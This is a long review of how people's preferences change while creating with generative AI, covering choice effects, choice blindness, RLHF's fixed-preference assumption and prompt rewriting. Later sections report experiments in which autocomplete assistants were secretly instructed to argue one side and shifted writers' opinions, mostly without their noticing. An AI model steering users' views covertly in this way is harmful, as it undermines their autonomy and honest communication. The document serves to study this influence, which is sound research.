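# How people's preferences change while they create with AI, and what this means for control

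## What it means for a preference to change during work with AI

People who write, draw or design with a generative AI system (a program that produces text, images or other work from a request) often end up wanting something other than what they first asked for. *Preference plasticity* is the tendency of a person's stated preferences to change while they interact with a system. Psychologists, economists and philosophers studied changing preferences long before such systems existed. Newer research is about how these changes affect control, meaning the user's power to get the result they want from the system. If the user's preferences change during the work, it is no longer obvious what would count as getting that result.

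Suppose the organiser of a jazz evening asks an image model for a muted, photographic poster. The model returns four pictures. She picks one, asks for changes, and repeats this with the new versions until, an hour later, she happily accepts a bright, flat illustration. Her final choice conflicts with her first request, yet neither is clearly a mistake. At least five things could have happened during that hour, and whether she was in control depends on which of them did.

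### Five explanations of the change

Discovery is a change that comes from learning what is possible or what one likes. Perhaps the organiser had never seen a flat illustration done well. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe a user who asks an assistant for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels too neutral and formal, but when the assistant asks what tone the user would like, the user does not know yet. An emotional draft is too much, and a toned-down one is too distant. It takes several more turns for the user to recognise the goal, a narrative that holds back emotion but still reveals something personal. Discovery also happens outside matters of taste. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of an interface for the mathematical discovery system AlphaEvolve, describes users who refine the problem itself as they learn how the system behaves.

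If the organiser discovered her final wish rather than inventing it, she was in control, and it is fair to judge the poster by that wish. But discovery and invention are hard to tell apart. Kim and colleagues assume that an assistant can only bring out wishes the user was already disposed to have. They concede, however, that some people start with no direction and form their wishes entirely during the exchange, which gives the assistant more influence over the outcome.

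Settling means lowering or moving a goal because the original was out of reach. In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), 10 of 24 participants called ChatGPT's refinement of images unpredictable. Some said it altered things they meant to keep, and others said it ignored specific instructions or made them describe the whole image again. An hour of this would weaken most people's attachment to a muted photograph. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) point out that stopping early can be rational, because each further detail takes time to convey and a good enough result may be worth more than a perfect one that takes longer. The organiser who settles may still prefer the photograph, or she may talk herself out of wanting it because she couldn't get it. Either way, she lacked control over what she asked for, even if she is content, though on Park and colleagues' account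 the time she saved may have been worth more to her than that control.

A choice effect occurs when people like an option more because they chose it or worked on it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarise research in which people came to value the option they had chosen more and the one they had rejected less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. They also cite work on sunk costs, which finds that people persist with a failing course because they have already invested in it. The organiser started with a loose idea and had worked for an hour, so both findings could apply. She made each choice herself, but her pleasure at the end is weak evidence that the system served her, because she might have grown just as fond of a different poster.

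System influence is a change caused by what the system shows, suggests or leaves out, whether or not anyone intends it. A short prompt, the written request that starts the process, leaves most of a picture undecided, so the model has to fill in the rest. Park and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a robot relaxing under a tree, which doesn't specify the kind of tree or the robot's colour. They warn that the model's guesses may lean towards majority taste. The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature* reports that the image-generation company Midjourney similarly said its algorithms had filled such gaps in line with the combined preferences and biases of its users.

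Some systems also revise the user's prompt before generating an image. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a language model does this automatically to improve the result. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt gives the scarf to the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a "warm, heartwarming style". A similar addition to the organiser's prompt could have brightened every poster she saw.

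Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 systems for open-ended tasks such as writing, coding and design. When a user forms a wish by choosing among the system's candidates, they write, different candidates would have produced a different wish. They also warn that after repeated suggestions, people may credit themselves with an idea the system introduced, which they call an "induced" intent. An organiser who did this would feel in control even though the system had set much of the direction.

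The remaining explanation is that the first request never stated the real wish. Suppose she wanted a poster that looked inviting and grown-up, and "muted, photographic" was her best attempt at saying so. Then she changed only her words, not her preference. Ram and colleagues distinguish this case, in which the user has an answer in mind but has not conveyed it, from a detail the user is happy to leave open and from a wish the user has not yet formed. On this explanation, she exercised control through the hour of revision, and a system that held her to her opening words would have failed her. Defining these cases is easier than detecting which one applies. Ram and colleagues classified what each system's design assumes, because a description of a system cannot show what its users had in mind.

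| Explanation | What changed | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Her knowledge of the options, or of her own taste | She turns down an equally good muted photograph and can say what she learned |
| Settling | What she will accept, and sometimes what she likes | She takes the photograph as soon as someone offers a good one |
| Choice effect | Her liking for the poster she picked and worked on | People who receive the same poster ready-made like it less |
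| System influence | Her wish, in the direction of what she saw | People who see other suggestions end up with other wishes |
| Unstated wish | Only her wording | She would have picked the illustration before the session began |

One person's history can seldom show whether she discovered a preference or formed it by choosing. An organiser whose preference came from the act of choosing (a choice effect) would also turn down the photograph, and might give reasons that sound like discovery. Telling the two apart requires comparing her with people who did not do the choosing. More than one explanation may also apply. For example, the system may supply only bright candidates, and an hour of picking among them may then make her fond of one.

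### Stated, revealed and constructed preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". "She wants a photographic poster" therefore means that she ranks photographs above whatever else she had in mind, but she may never have compared them with flat illustrations. In that case, her final choice between the two forms a new preference rather than reversing an old one.

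Philosophers call such a ranking incomplete, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several kinds of gap. The clearest case of discovery is when there is exactly one way to complete the ranking, which the person could find by reflection or observation. Sometimes several completions are equally open, and no prior fact about the person determines which she will reach. Some gaps never close, because the person cannot weigh the advantages of the two options against each other.

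A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a prompt, a rating or a survey. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. In the simplest case, if someone picks X from a set that also contains Y, we infer that X is at least as good as Y for that person. This inference covers only the options in the set. If the organiser's last four candidates included no decent photograph, her choice of the illustration doesn't show how she ranks it against one. The set can also change what an option means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor would stay at a friend's house for tea, but leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

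A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asking for something or choosing, rather than one they already had. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea to psychology experiments in which people's answers change with how the question is framed and whether they choose, rate or price the options. "Constructed" describes where a preference came from, while "stated" and "revealed" describe the evidence for it, so the organiser's prompt may state a preference that she constructed while typing.

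A belief is at fault if it doesn't fit the world, but a preference isn't, because someone with a desire wants the world to fit the desire. The two are easy to confuse because many preferences rest on beliefs. Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because it prevents cavities may drop the preference if they stop believing that it does. Likewise, the organiser may have wanted a photograph only because she thought it would fill the room. If she now thinks an illustration will fill it better, her aim hasn't changed, and someone can ask whether her new belief is true. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in information, chiefly about prices and income, could explain much that looks like changing taste, including fashion and the effects of marketing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as doubtful that such models can cover every case, and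 treats changes in basic values separately.

An attitude here means a favourable or unfavourable view of one thing on its own. The organiser can come to like illustrations much more than before and still prefer photographs. A five-star rating of the finished poster records her attitude to it, but is little evidence of her preference unless she also rates an alternative.

Moods are harder to separate from preferences. Kanwal and Tran count the effects of hunger and arousal as real changes in preference, because these states change what people find desirable at the time. But for a poster that will hang for a month, a liking that is gone by the next morning is a poor guide, and it makes sense to call it a mood. There is no sharp boundary between the two, and where to draw it depends on how long the result has to please.

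### How people steer a generative system

Steering usually runs in a loop. The user writes a prompt, the system produces an output, and the user asks for a revision or picks a version to continue from. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to describe the subject, composition, style and constraints, inspect the result, request one change at a time and repeat the details that must survive. It also advises them to restate the critical constraints if the result drifts, and to ask for "photorealistic" explicitly when that is the goal. Users can steer with more than text. *A Design Space for Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026), which covers 51 systems, lists sliders, sketching, dragging, brushing, example images and inpainting, in which the model redraws part of a picture.

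This advice suits a user who starts with a target and compares each output with it. Seeing the outputs can also give the user new targets. One prompt in OpenAI's guide asks for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship, and leaves the trophy's design to the model. One version has a crown on the trophy and another has a laurel wreath. A user who likes the wreath now wants something the prompt didn't mention.

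Ram and colleagues found that systems frequently produce something first and ask the user to react to it, because generating candidates now takes little effort. Recognising a good answer is often easier than describing one, but this approach exposes even users with settled wishes to a stream of alternatives. Nearly all the systems in the review also acted on whatever the user communicated without distinguishing a tentative idea from a firm commitment. If the organiser meant "muted" as a passing thought and "photographic" as a requirement, such a system would treat the two alike.

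### Training on people's ratings

Developers build a similar assumption into the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train assistants, a model produces alternative answers to a request and a person marks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

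Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the model of choice that usually underlies this step, known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person picks an option rises with the exponential of its value to them. For two answers, A and B, that gives:

P(A over B) = exp(βU(A)) / [exp(βU(A)) + exp(βU(B))]

Here U is the value of an answer to the person, and β measures how consistently their choices follow that value. When β is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either answer, and when β is large, they almost always choose the better one. The formula doesn't let U depend on the time or on what the person has just seen. If the organiser picks the photograph at eight o'clock and the illustration at nine, a developer who fits one U to both picks will interpret the change as inconsistency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this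 kind of training treats preferences as static, complete, and independent of context and other people.

Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation* that raters typically judge an immediate response to a single query, although preferences may evolve during a joint task. In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) observe that standard methods for image models optimise one reward for a whole population and neglect individual users.

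Personalisation fits an AI system to a particular person's preferences but only partly accounts for when they hold those preferences. The early version of Midjourney's personalisation feature needed at least 200 ratings or likes before it could fill the gaps in a prompt according to one user's taste. *PrefGen* (2025) goes further by treating a user's history as a sequence of short, fairly stable periods, and it can generate images to match the latest one. That allows for drift over a long history, but a change of mind within a single hour would probably fall inside one period. Kanwal and Tran argue that governing such changes in preference should be a central task of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.

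### Questions for the evidence

The organiser's case shows only that preferences can change during work with AI, not how much they change or which of the five explanations accounts for the change. Estimating its size requires a record of what people wanted beforehand, and finding its cause requires a comparison with people who saw other options or none.

To measure satisfaction and control after preferences have changed, researchers can judge the poster by the preferences she held before the interaction (the original standard) or by those she held after it (the final standard). The illustration fails by the original standard but succeeds by the final one. Asking her how much control she had measures felt control, which may not match how close she came to either goal. Tests of steerability avoid this problem by giving users a fixed goal and measuring how well they can guide a model to an output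 it can produce, but these tests also exclude changes of mind.

Should a system that detects a change follow the new wish, keep to the original request, or check with the user? The answer may depend largely on reflective endorsement, meaning whether the organiser would still approve of the change in her taste after thinking about how it came about.

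## Psychology experiments on preferences formed by choosing

The idea that people construct preferences comes largely from experiments on gambling. Economists had assumed that someone who prefers one bet to another will show it however a researcher asks, whether by choosing the bet, rating it higher or asking a higher price to sell it. Psychologists call this assumption procedure invariance. If it fails, the same person can give two conflicting answers even if nothing has changed their mind.

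### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested the assumption with pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

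In the first experiment, 173 students were shown pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Students who reversed had felt as strongly about their choices as those who were consistent, so indifference is a poor explanation for the reversals.

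Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it for the risk. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets, so the odds matter more. When students named the highest price they would pay for a bet, rather than the lowest they would accept, their prices for long shots were much lower and they reversed less often. When 14 students played for real money, they still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet, even after the experimenter had shown them each pair three times and reminded them of their earlier answers.

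*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of attempts to eliminate preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In a Las Vegas casino, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safe bet from one pair set a higher selling price on the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding and listed thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted despite their controls. Other economists later eliminated them in experimental markets where participants repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

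Reversals happen partly because prices and winnings are both amounts of money, which draws attention to the winnings when people set a price. When researchers replaced some of the cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week of free cinema, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering.

The experiments show that the form of a question affects the answer. They support less firmly the claim that people form their preferences by answering, since a person could already have a definite preference that one of the two questions distorts. Either way, the jazz evening organiser's prompt and final pick could conflict even if her taste stayed the same for the whole hour, because she wrote the prompt by describing one poster in words and made the pick by comparing several pictures.

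### The free-choice experiment

To find out whether choosing itself changes a preference, a researcher has to measure the preference before and after a choice. Jack Brehm did this in 1956, and many psychologists have since copied his design, known as the free-choice experiment. *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018) describes a typical version. Participants rate or rank a set of items, such as household goods. They then choose between two they liked about equally, often knowing they will take the chosen one home. Finally, they rate or rank all the items again.

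The spread is the amount by which the chosen item rises plus the amount by which the rejected one falls. For fifty years, researchers kept finding a positive spread. Most explained it by cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. Someone who chooses a hairdryer over a toaster still remembers the toaster's good points, and can feel better by playing them down. According to a rival account, self-perception theory, people work out what they like partly from what they have chosen.

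### Chen and Risen's objection

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) argued that the experiment can produce a positive spread even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone's true liking is 6 out of 10 for poster A and 4 for poster B, but because ratings are imprecise, she rates both 5.

| | Poster A | Poster B |
|---|---|---|
| True liking throughout | 6 | 4 |
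| First rating | 5 | 5 |
| Choice | Chosen | Rejected |
| Second rating, on average | 6 | 4 |

She picks A because she likes it more. When she rates the posters again, she makes new errors that are unrelated to the old ones, so on average her ratings match her true liking, which is 6 for A and 4 for the other poster. The chosen poster has gone up by 1 and the rejected one down by 1, a spread of 2. The usual reading of the experiment is that choosing changed her preferences, but her liking for each poster stayed the same throughout.

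Errors like these don't cancel out across many participants, because researchers sort the posters into chosen and rejected, which makes everyone's corrections point the same way. Another person who rated both posters 5 may truly like B at 6 and A at 4. If researchers tracked only poster A, his rating would fall by as much as hers rose, and the average change would be zero. But he chooses B, so the researchers count the rise in B as the rise of a chosen poster, and he also gets a spread of 2.

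The false effect shrinks as choices become less reliable. If people pick the poster they like more only three times in four, the average spread is ¾ × 2 + ¼ × (−2) = 1. The effect disappears only when the choice is unrelated to what they like.

Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment with four-year-olds. The researchers took three items that a child had rated equally, let the child choose between two of them, and then offered the rejected item against the third. Children took the rejected item 37% of the time, against 53% in a control group that had made no first choice. Fixed preferences could produce this gap even if rejecting an item didn't make children like it less. If a child picks item A over item B, only three of the six possible rankings of A, B and the third item, C, fit that choice. Two of those three put C above B, so a child with fixed preferences would take B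 over C about a third of the time, not half.

*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) confirmed the problem by simulating participants whose true preferences never changed. The simulated participants still showed a clear spread after hard choices and almost none after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so finding it in real people does not rule out the error.

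However, Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's general theorem is false, because fixed preferences can also produce a zero or negative spread when the two first ratings differ. They proved that it does hold when the first ratings are equal, as in the example above. They agreed that researchers should abandon the old design, but argued that decades of consistently positive results are still some evidence that choosing changes preferences.

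### What survives better controls

Chen and Risen addressed this problem by changing the order of the steps for a control group. Eighty students ranked 15 art prints twice. They also chose between the prints they had placed seventh and ninth in the first ranking, half of them before the second ranking and half after it. The average spread was 2.20 places for students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after it. A choice made after the second ranking can't have affected it, so most of the apparent effect came from sorting, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

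In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places compared with 0.94, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Another solution is to make sure that the choice reveals nothing about people's existing preferences. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, who flashed meaningless strings of letters on a screen for two thousandths of a second and told people they were choosing between holiday destinations shown there. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but not to destinations that a computer had picked for them. Selinger and Tapp suggest the simpler fix of having everyone choose between the same two items, fixed in advance. If preferences never change, the two rankings are interchangeable. Swapping them would reverse the sign of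 the spread, so its average must be zero.

Researchers usually express the size of the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions measured in standard deviations. Izuma and Murayama pooled four controlled studies and got 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncontrolled studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants. They found an effect of 0.40 and no sign that publication bias explained it.

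A large experiment in *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2023) found no evidence that choosing a lottery makes people more likely to choose it again. The researchers paid participants according to their choices. They randomly paired a target lottery with a plainly worse or plainly better one, so that nearly everyone chose or rejected the target as planned. Participants then made eight choices, each between a target and a new lottery. Those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them.

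These results are compatible. The lotteries had exact odds and payoffs, and the first choice was so easy that nobody had to talk themselves into it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say they did not test choices involving trade-offs. Choosing between two appealing posters does involve trade-offs, and a poster has no payoff that people can check their liking against. For that kind of decision, the best estimate is that choosing has a real but modest effect on preferences.

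It is less certain how long the shift lasts. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked students to rate features of a job, such as the salary and the commute, choose between two offers, and then rate the features again. Ratings moved in favour of the chosen job, but had returned to their starting level a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Sorting alone would not explain this, because it would leave the same gap in the later ratings. Earlier studies by the same group found that most of the shift happens before people commit to a decision, as one option starts to look better.

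Varadarajan, Mahwish and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language*, repeated the job task with 502 people and again found an average shift towards the chosen job, but they did not include a control for sorting or a delayed rating. A study described in PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reported that people still gave higher ratings to holiday destinations three years after choosing them. Izuma and Murayama doubt this result. As a control, the same participants made further choices three years later, after rating the destinations again, but choices made so far apart may not be equally reliable. The study also did not report a significant difference between the two conditions at that point.

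### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they get something they didn't choose. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and picked the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants did not point out 87% of the swaps at the time. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Researchers named the effect choice blindness.

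*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* replicated the basic result with a computerised version in Singapore, in which participants pointed out 16.9% of the swaps. Their preferences also moved towards the faces they were led to believe they had chosen. Chen and Risen's objection can't explain the shift towards these swapped faces, since participants had originally rejected them. The shift lasted for minutes but not for days or weeks.

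People may notice more swaps than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps. The researchers then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and they rarely picked an unswapped pair, so they were not guessing. Their pupils had also widened at the unreported swaps, which suggests that they noticed them at the time.

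Ten participants never mentioned the wrong pictures during the task, and nine of them explained later that they had thought the pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for liking the picture in front of them anyway. So people can defend a choice they didn't make without having lost track of what they wanted. The organiser's ability to explain why an illustration is better is therefore only slight evidence that she discovered this, since she might have explained the merits of a photograph just as fluently.

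It also makes a user's silence hard to interpret. If an image model changes a detail she wanted to keep and she carries on without complaint, she may have missed the change, come to like it, or disliked it but assumed that this is how the system works.

### The other options on the screen

The experiments so far gave people two options at a time, while image generators often show a grid. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) studied how the other images in a grid affect which one people choose. Despite the title, they used posters they had made by hand, because image models vary too unpredictably for a controlled test. For each of eight themes, they arranged posters on a scale from very sparse (−3) to very busy (+3). A high-variance grid of eight posters covered the whole scale, with two similar posters in the middle. A low-variance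 grid contained only posters between −1 and +1.

Fifty participants picked the poster they liked most from each grid. They chose one of the two central posters in 56% of the high-variance trials and 34% of the low-variance ones, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Chen and Jiao suggest that people who see many pictures at once automatically form an impression of the average and are drawn towards it. Participants gave similar reasons whether or not they had picked a central poster. They cited "more attractive" as the reason for 46% of central picks and 43% of other picks. Chen and Jiao take this similarity as a sign that people were unaware of being drawn towards the average.

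The gap between 56% and 34% is hard to interpret. Each low-variance grid had four posters at the central position, but the analysis counted only two of them, so some picks probably went to the other two instead. The central posters may also have been better. Someone who dislikes both bare and cluttered designs would choose the middle of a wide range every time, and would have more trouble deciding among eight moderate posters. Chen and Jiao also mention that people may avoid extremes, or may favour options that look like a compromise.

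The experiment shows that the set on offer changes what people pick, as they picked the same two posters much more often in one grid than in the other. But this could happen without any change in how people ranked those posters, because a poster is picked more often when the alternatives are worse. To test whether the set also changes the ranking, researchers could place the same poster in the middle of one grid and at the edge of another, with equally good alternatives in both.

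### From short tasks to long creative work

Participants in these experiments didn't make anything; they chose among finished items that someone else had selected, and they couldn't ask for another version. The results therefore leave out any attachment that comes from an hour's work. They also leave out the user's main defence against poor options, which is to describe something else. Most tasks involved one choice per pair or grid, so the experiments don't show whether dozens of choices that build on each other would add up to a large change in taste or cancel out.

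Low stakes are a smaller problem for these experiments than they might appear. People still reversed their preferences when real money was involved, and Chen and Risen found a larger choice effect when students knew they would own the print. Grassi and colleagues found that a chance to win vouchers made no clear difference to how often people reported swaps. A market that repeatedly penalized inconsistency did remove reversals, but someone designing a poster gets no comparable feedback.

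Short-lived effects could matter more in creative work than in the laboratory. When a student's ratings of a job return to normal after 15 minutes, the shift has no lasting effect. But when the organiser picks an image, it often becomes the starting point for the next four. If a passing preference for the brighter version lasts through several rounds, the final poster may still reflect it after the preference has gone.

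Chen and Risen's objection applies to records of people using these systems. A prompt, like a first rating, is an imprecise measure of what someone wants, and their later choices reveal more about it. Suppose a company sorts images into those users chose and those they rejected, then compares users' opening prompts with their final ratings of the images. It will tend to find that preferences moved towards the chosen images, even if users wanted the same thing throughout. To measure the real change, the company would need a control group like Chen and Risen's, in which users state their wishes twice before they choose anything.

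## Randomised experiments on writing with a biased assistant

System influence is hard to identify in one person's history, because nobody can see what she would have wanted after different suggestions. Experiments can identify it in groups. If researchers randomly give people assistants that lean in different directions, a consistent difference in the groups' later views must come from the assistants. The best-developed experiments of this kind study political opinions and use autocomplete, software that suggests the next words while someone is typing.

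### The social media experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, using a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit. About a third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. For half of those with an assistant, the researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, to argue the opposite. When a writer paused for about 1.5 seconds, grey text appeared that continued their sentence, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key.

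In early trials, the model's suggestions agreed with writers who argued strongly for the other side. To keep the assistant one-sided, the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. After that, 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so its suggestions would probably oppose a writer's firm view less.

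Another 500 people labelled the opinion in each sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, so convenience explains part of it. But the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

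The assistants also affected people's survey answers after the task. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one by 0.19.

Jakesch and colleagues did not measure participants' views before the task because they worried that stating a view would commit people to it. Instead, they asked afterwards what participants had believed before. The assistant affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, their real earlier views should have been about the same across groups, so the difference probably lies in how people remembered or reported them. This matters for anyone who wants to judge a result by the original standard. If the jazz evening organiser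 says after an hour what she wanted at the start, her answer may already reflect the posters she has seen.

### Two larger experiments

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026, titled *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. It reports two preregistered experiments (the researchers recorded their plans in advance) with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

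In one experiment, 1,485 people each wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

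Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. On average, people who had written with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. An average difference of half a point could mean that half the group moved by one point, or that one person in eight moved from "no" to "yes".

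Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect than writing with the assistant, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift. But participants saw the whole list before they began writing, while the assistant's suggestions appeared one at a time and fitted the sentence in progress. The suggestions may have been more persuasive only because they were more timely.

Roughly 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions also shifted. This group was self-selected. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing started out further from the assistant's position than average, and comparing them with the control group would understate how far they moved.

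The other experiment supplied the missing baseline by asking its 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", it continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who used the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the side it argued for, while people who wrote alone did not move.

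The 2023 results are hard to explain by saying that the assistant only helped people express what they already thought. Assistants with opposite biases moved similar groups in opposite directions, and the two shifts can't both have brought people closer to their groups' original views.

Most participants didn't notice the bias. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the 2023 study, people who already agreed with the assistant were less likely to notice that it was one-sided (10%, compared with 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted).

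In the four-topic experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings help against misinformation, and that a warning may need to appear alongside each suggestion.

### Why the opinions moved

One explanation is that people come to hold a view by writing it. Cognitive dissonance or self-perception could produce this effect, with the written text in place of a choice, and the result would resemble the shift towards swapped faces in choice blindness experiments. Jakesch and colleagues found the strongest influence among people who accepted many suggestions, but this is weak support because people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more. The simplest version of this account, in which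 pressing the tab key commits the writer to a view, doesn't explain the influence on people who accepted no suggestions. The account could still apply to them if reading the suggestions led them to write more one-sided sentences of their own.

Suggestions may also crowd out other thoughts. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions with a biased assistant. One complained, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". The interviewees generally asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, and rarely whether they would have thought of it. They still felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion,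 although they had no say in which ideas appeared.

The same pattern appears on a larger scale in the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant had suggestions on their screens for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. Bhat and colleagues simulated when suggestions would have appeared to people writing alone, and the total was 72 seconds. They therefore estimate that people with an assistant spent at least 37 seconds evaluating its suggestions. People with the favourable assistant focused on global connections in their essays, while those with the critical assistant focused on addiction and bullying. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

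Crowding out can explain how an assistant influences people who reject everything it offers. Two interviewees disliked the suggestions so much that they argued against them, and so still wrote about the topics the assistant had raised. In the logs, the link between suggested topics and written topics remained after the researchers accounted for directly accepted text. This shows that suggestions change what people write about, but not that the narrower set of topics changed their opinions in the survey.

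People may also treat suggestions as a sign of what is normal or well informed. Only 15% of the participants whose view the 2023 assistant contradicted said it lacked knowledge or expertise. One interviewee thought the sentences sounded as if they were written by someone who had researched the subject, and after a while began accepting them without reading to the end. But participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to agree. The failed warnings are also some evidence against this explanation, because people who take suggestions as a fair sample of informed opinion should discount them when told they are biased.

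The experiments rule out the explanation that people were just reading new arguments, but they don't separate the effect of writing one-sided sentences from the effect of suggestions crowding out other thoughts. Williams-Ceci says they were not designed to. A future experiment could separate the two by having some participants list their own points before any suggestions appear. The shift should then shrink if it comes from crowding out, but persist if it comes from writing one-sided sentences, as long as participants still write them. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on the project, turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, though the experiments did not test whether that helps.

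### Judgements that drift towards an AI's

Opinions about testing or fracking have no agreed correct answer, so it is hard to say whether a change of opinion is an improvement or a mistake. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used tasks with correct answers. In one, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on those answers, and it exaggerated the bias, calling 65% of new sets more sad.

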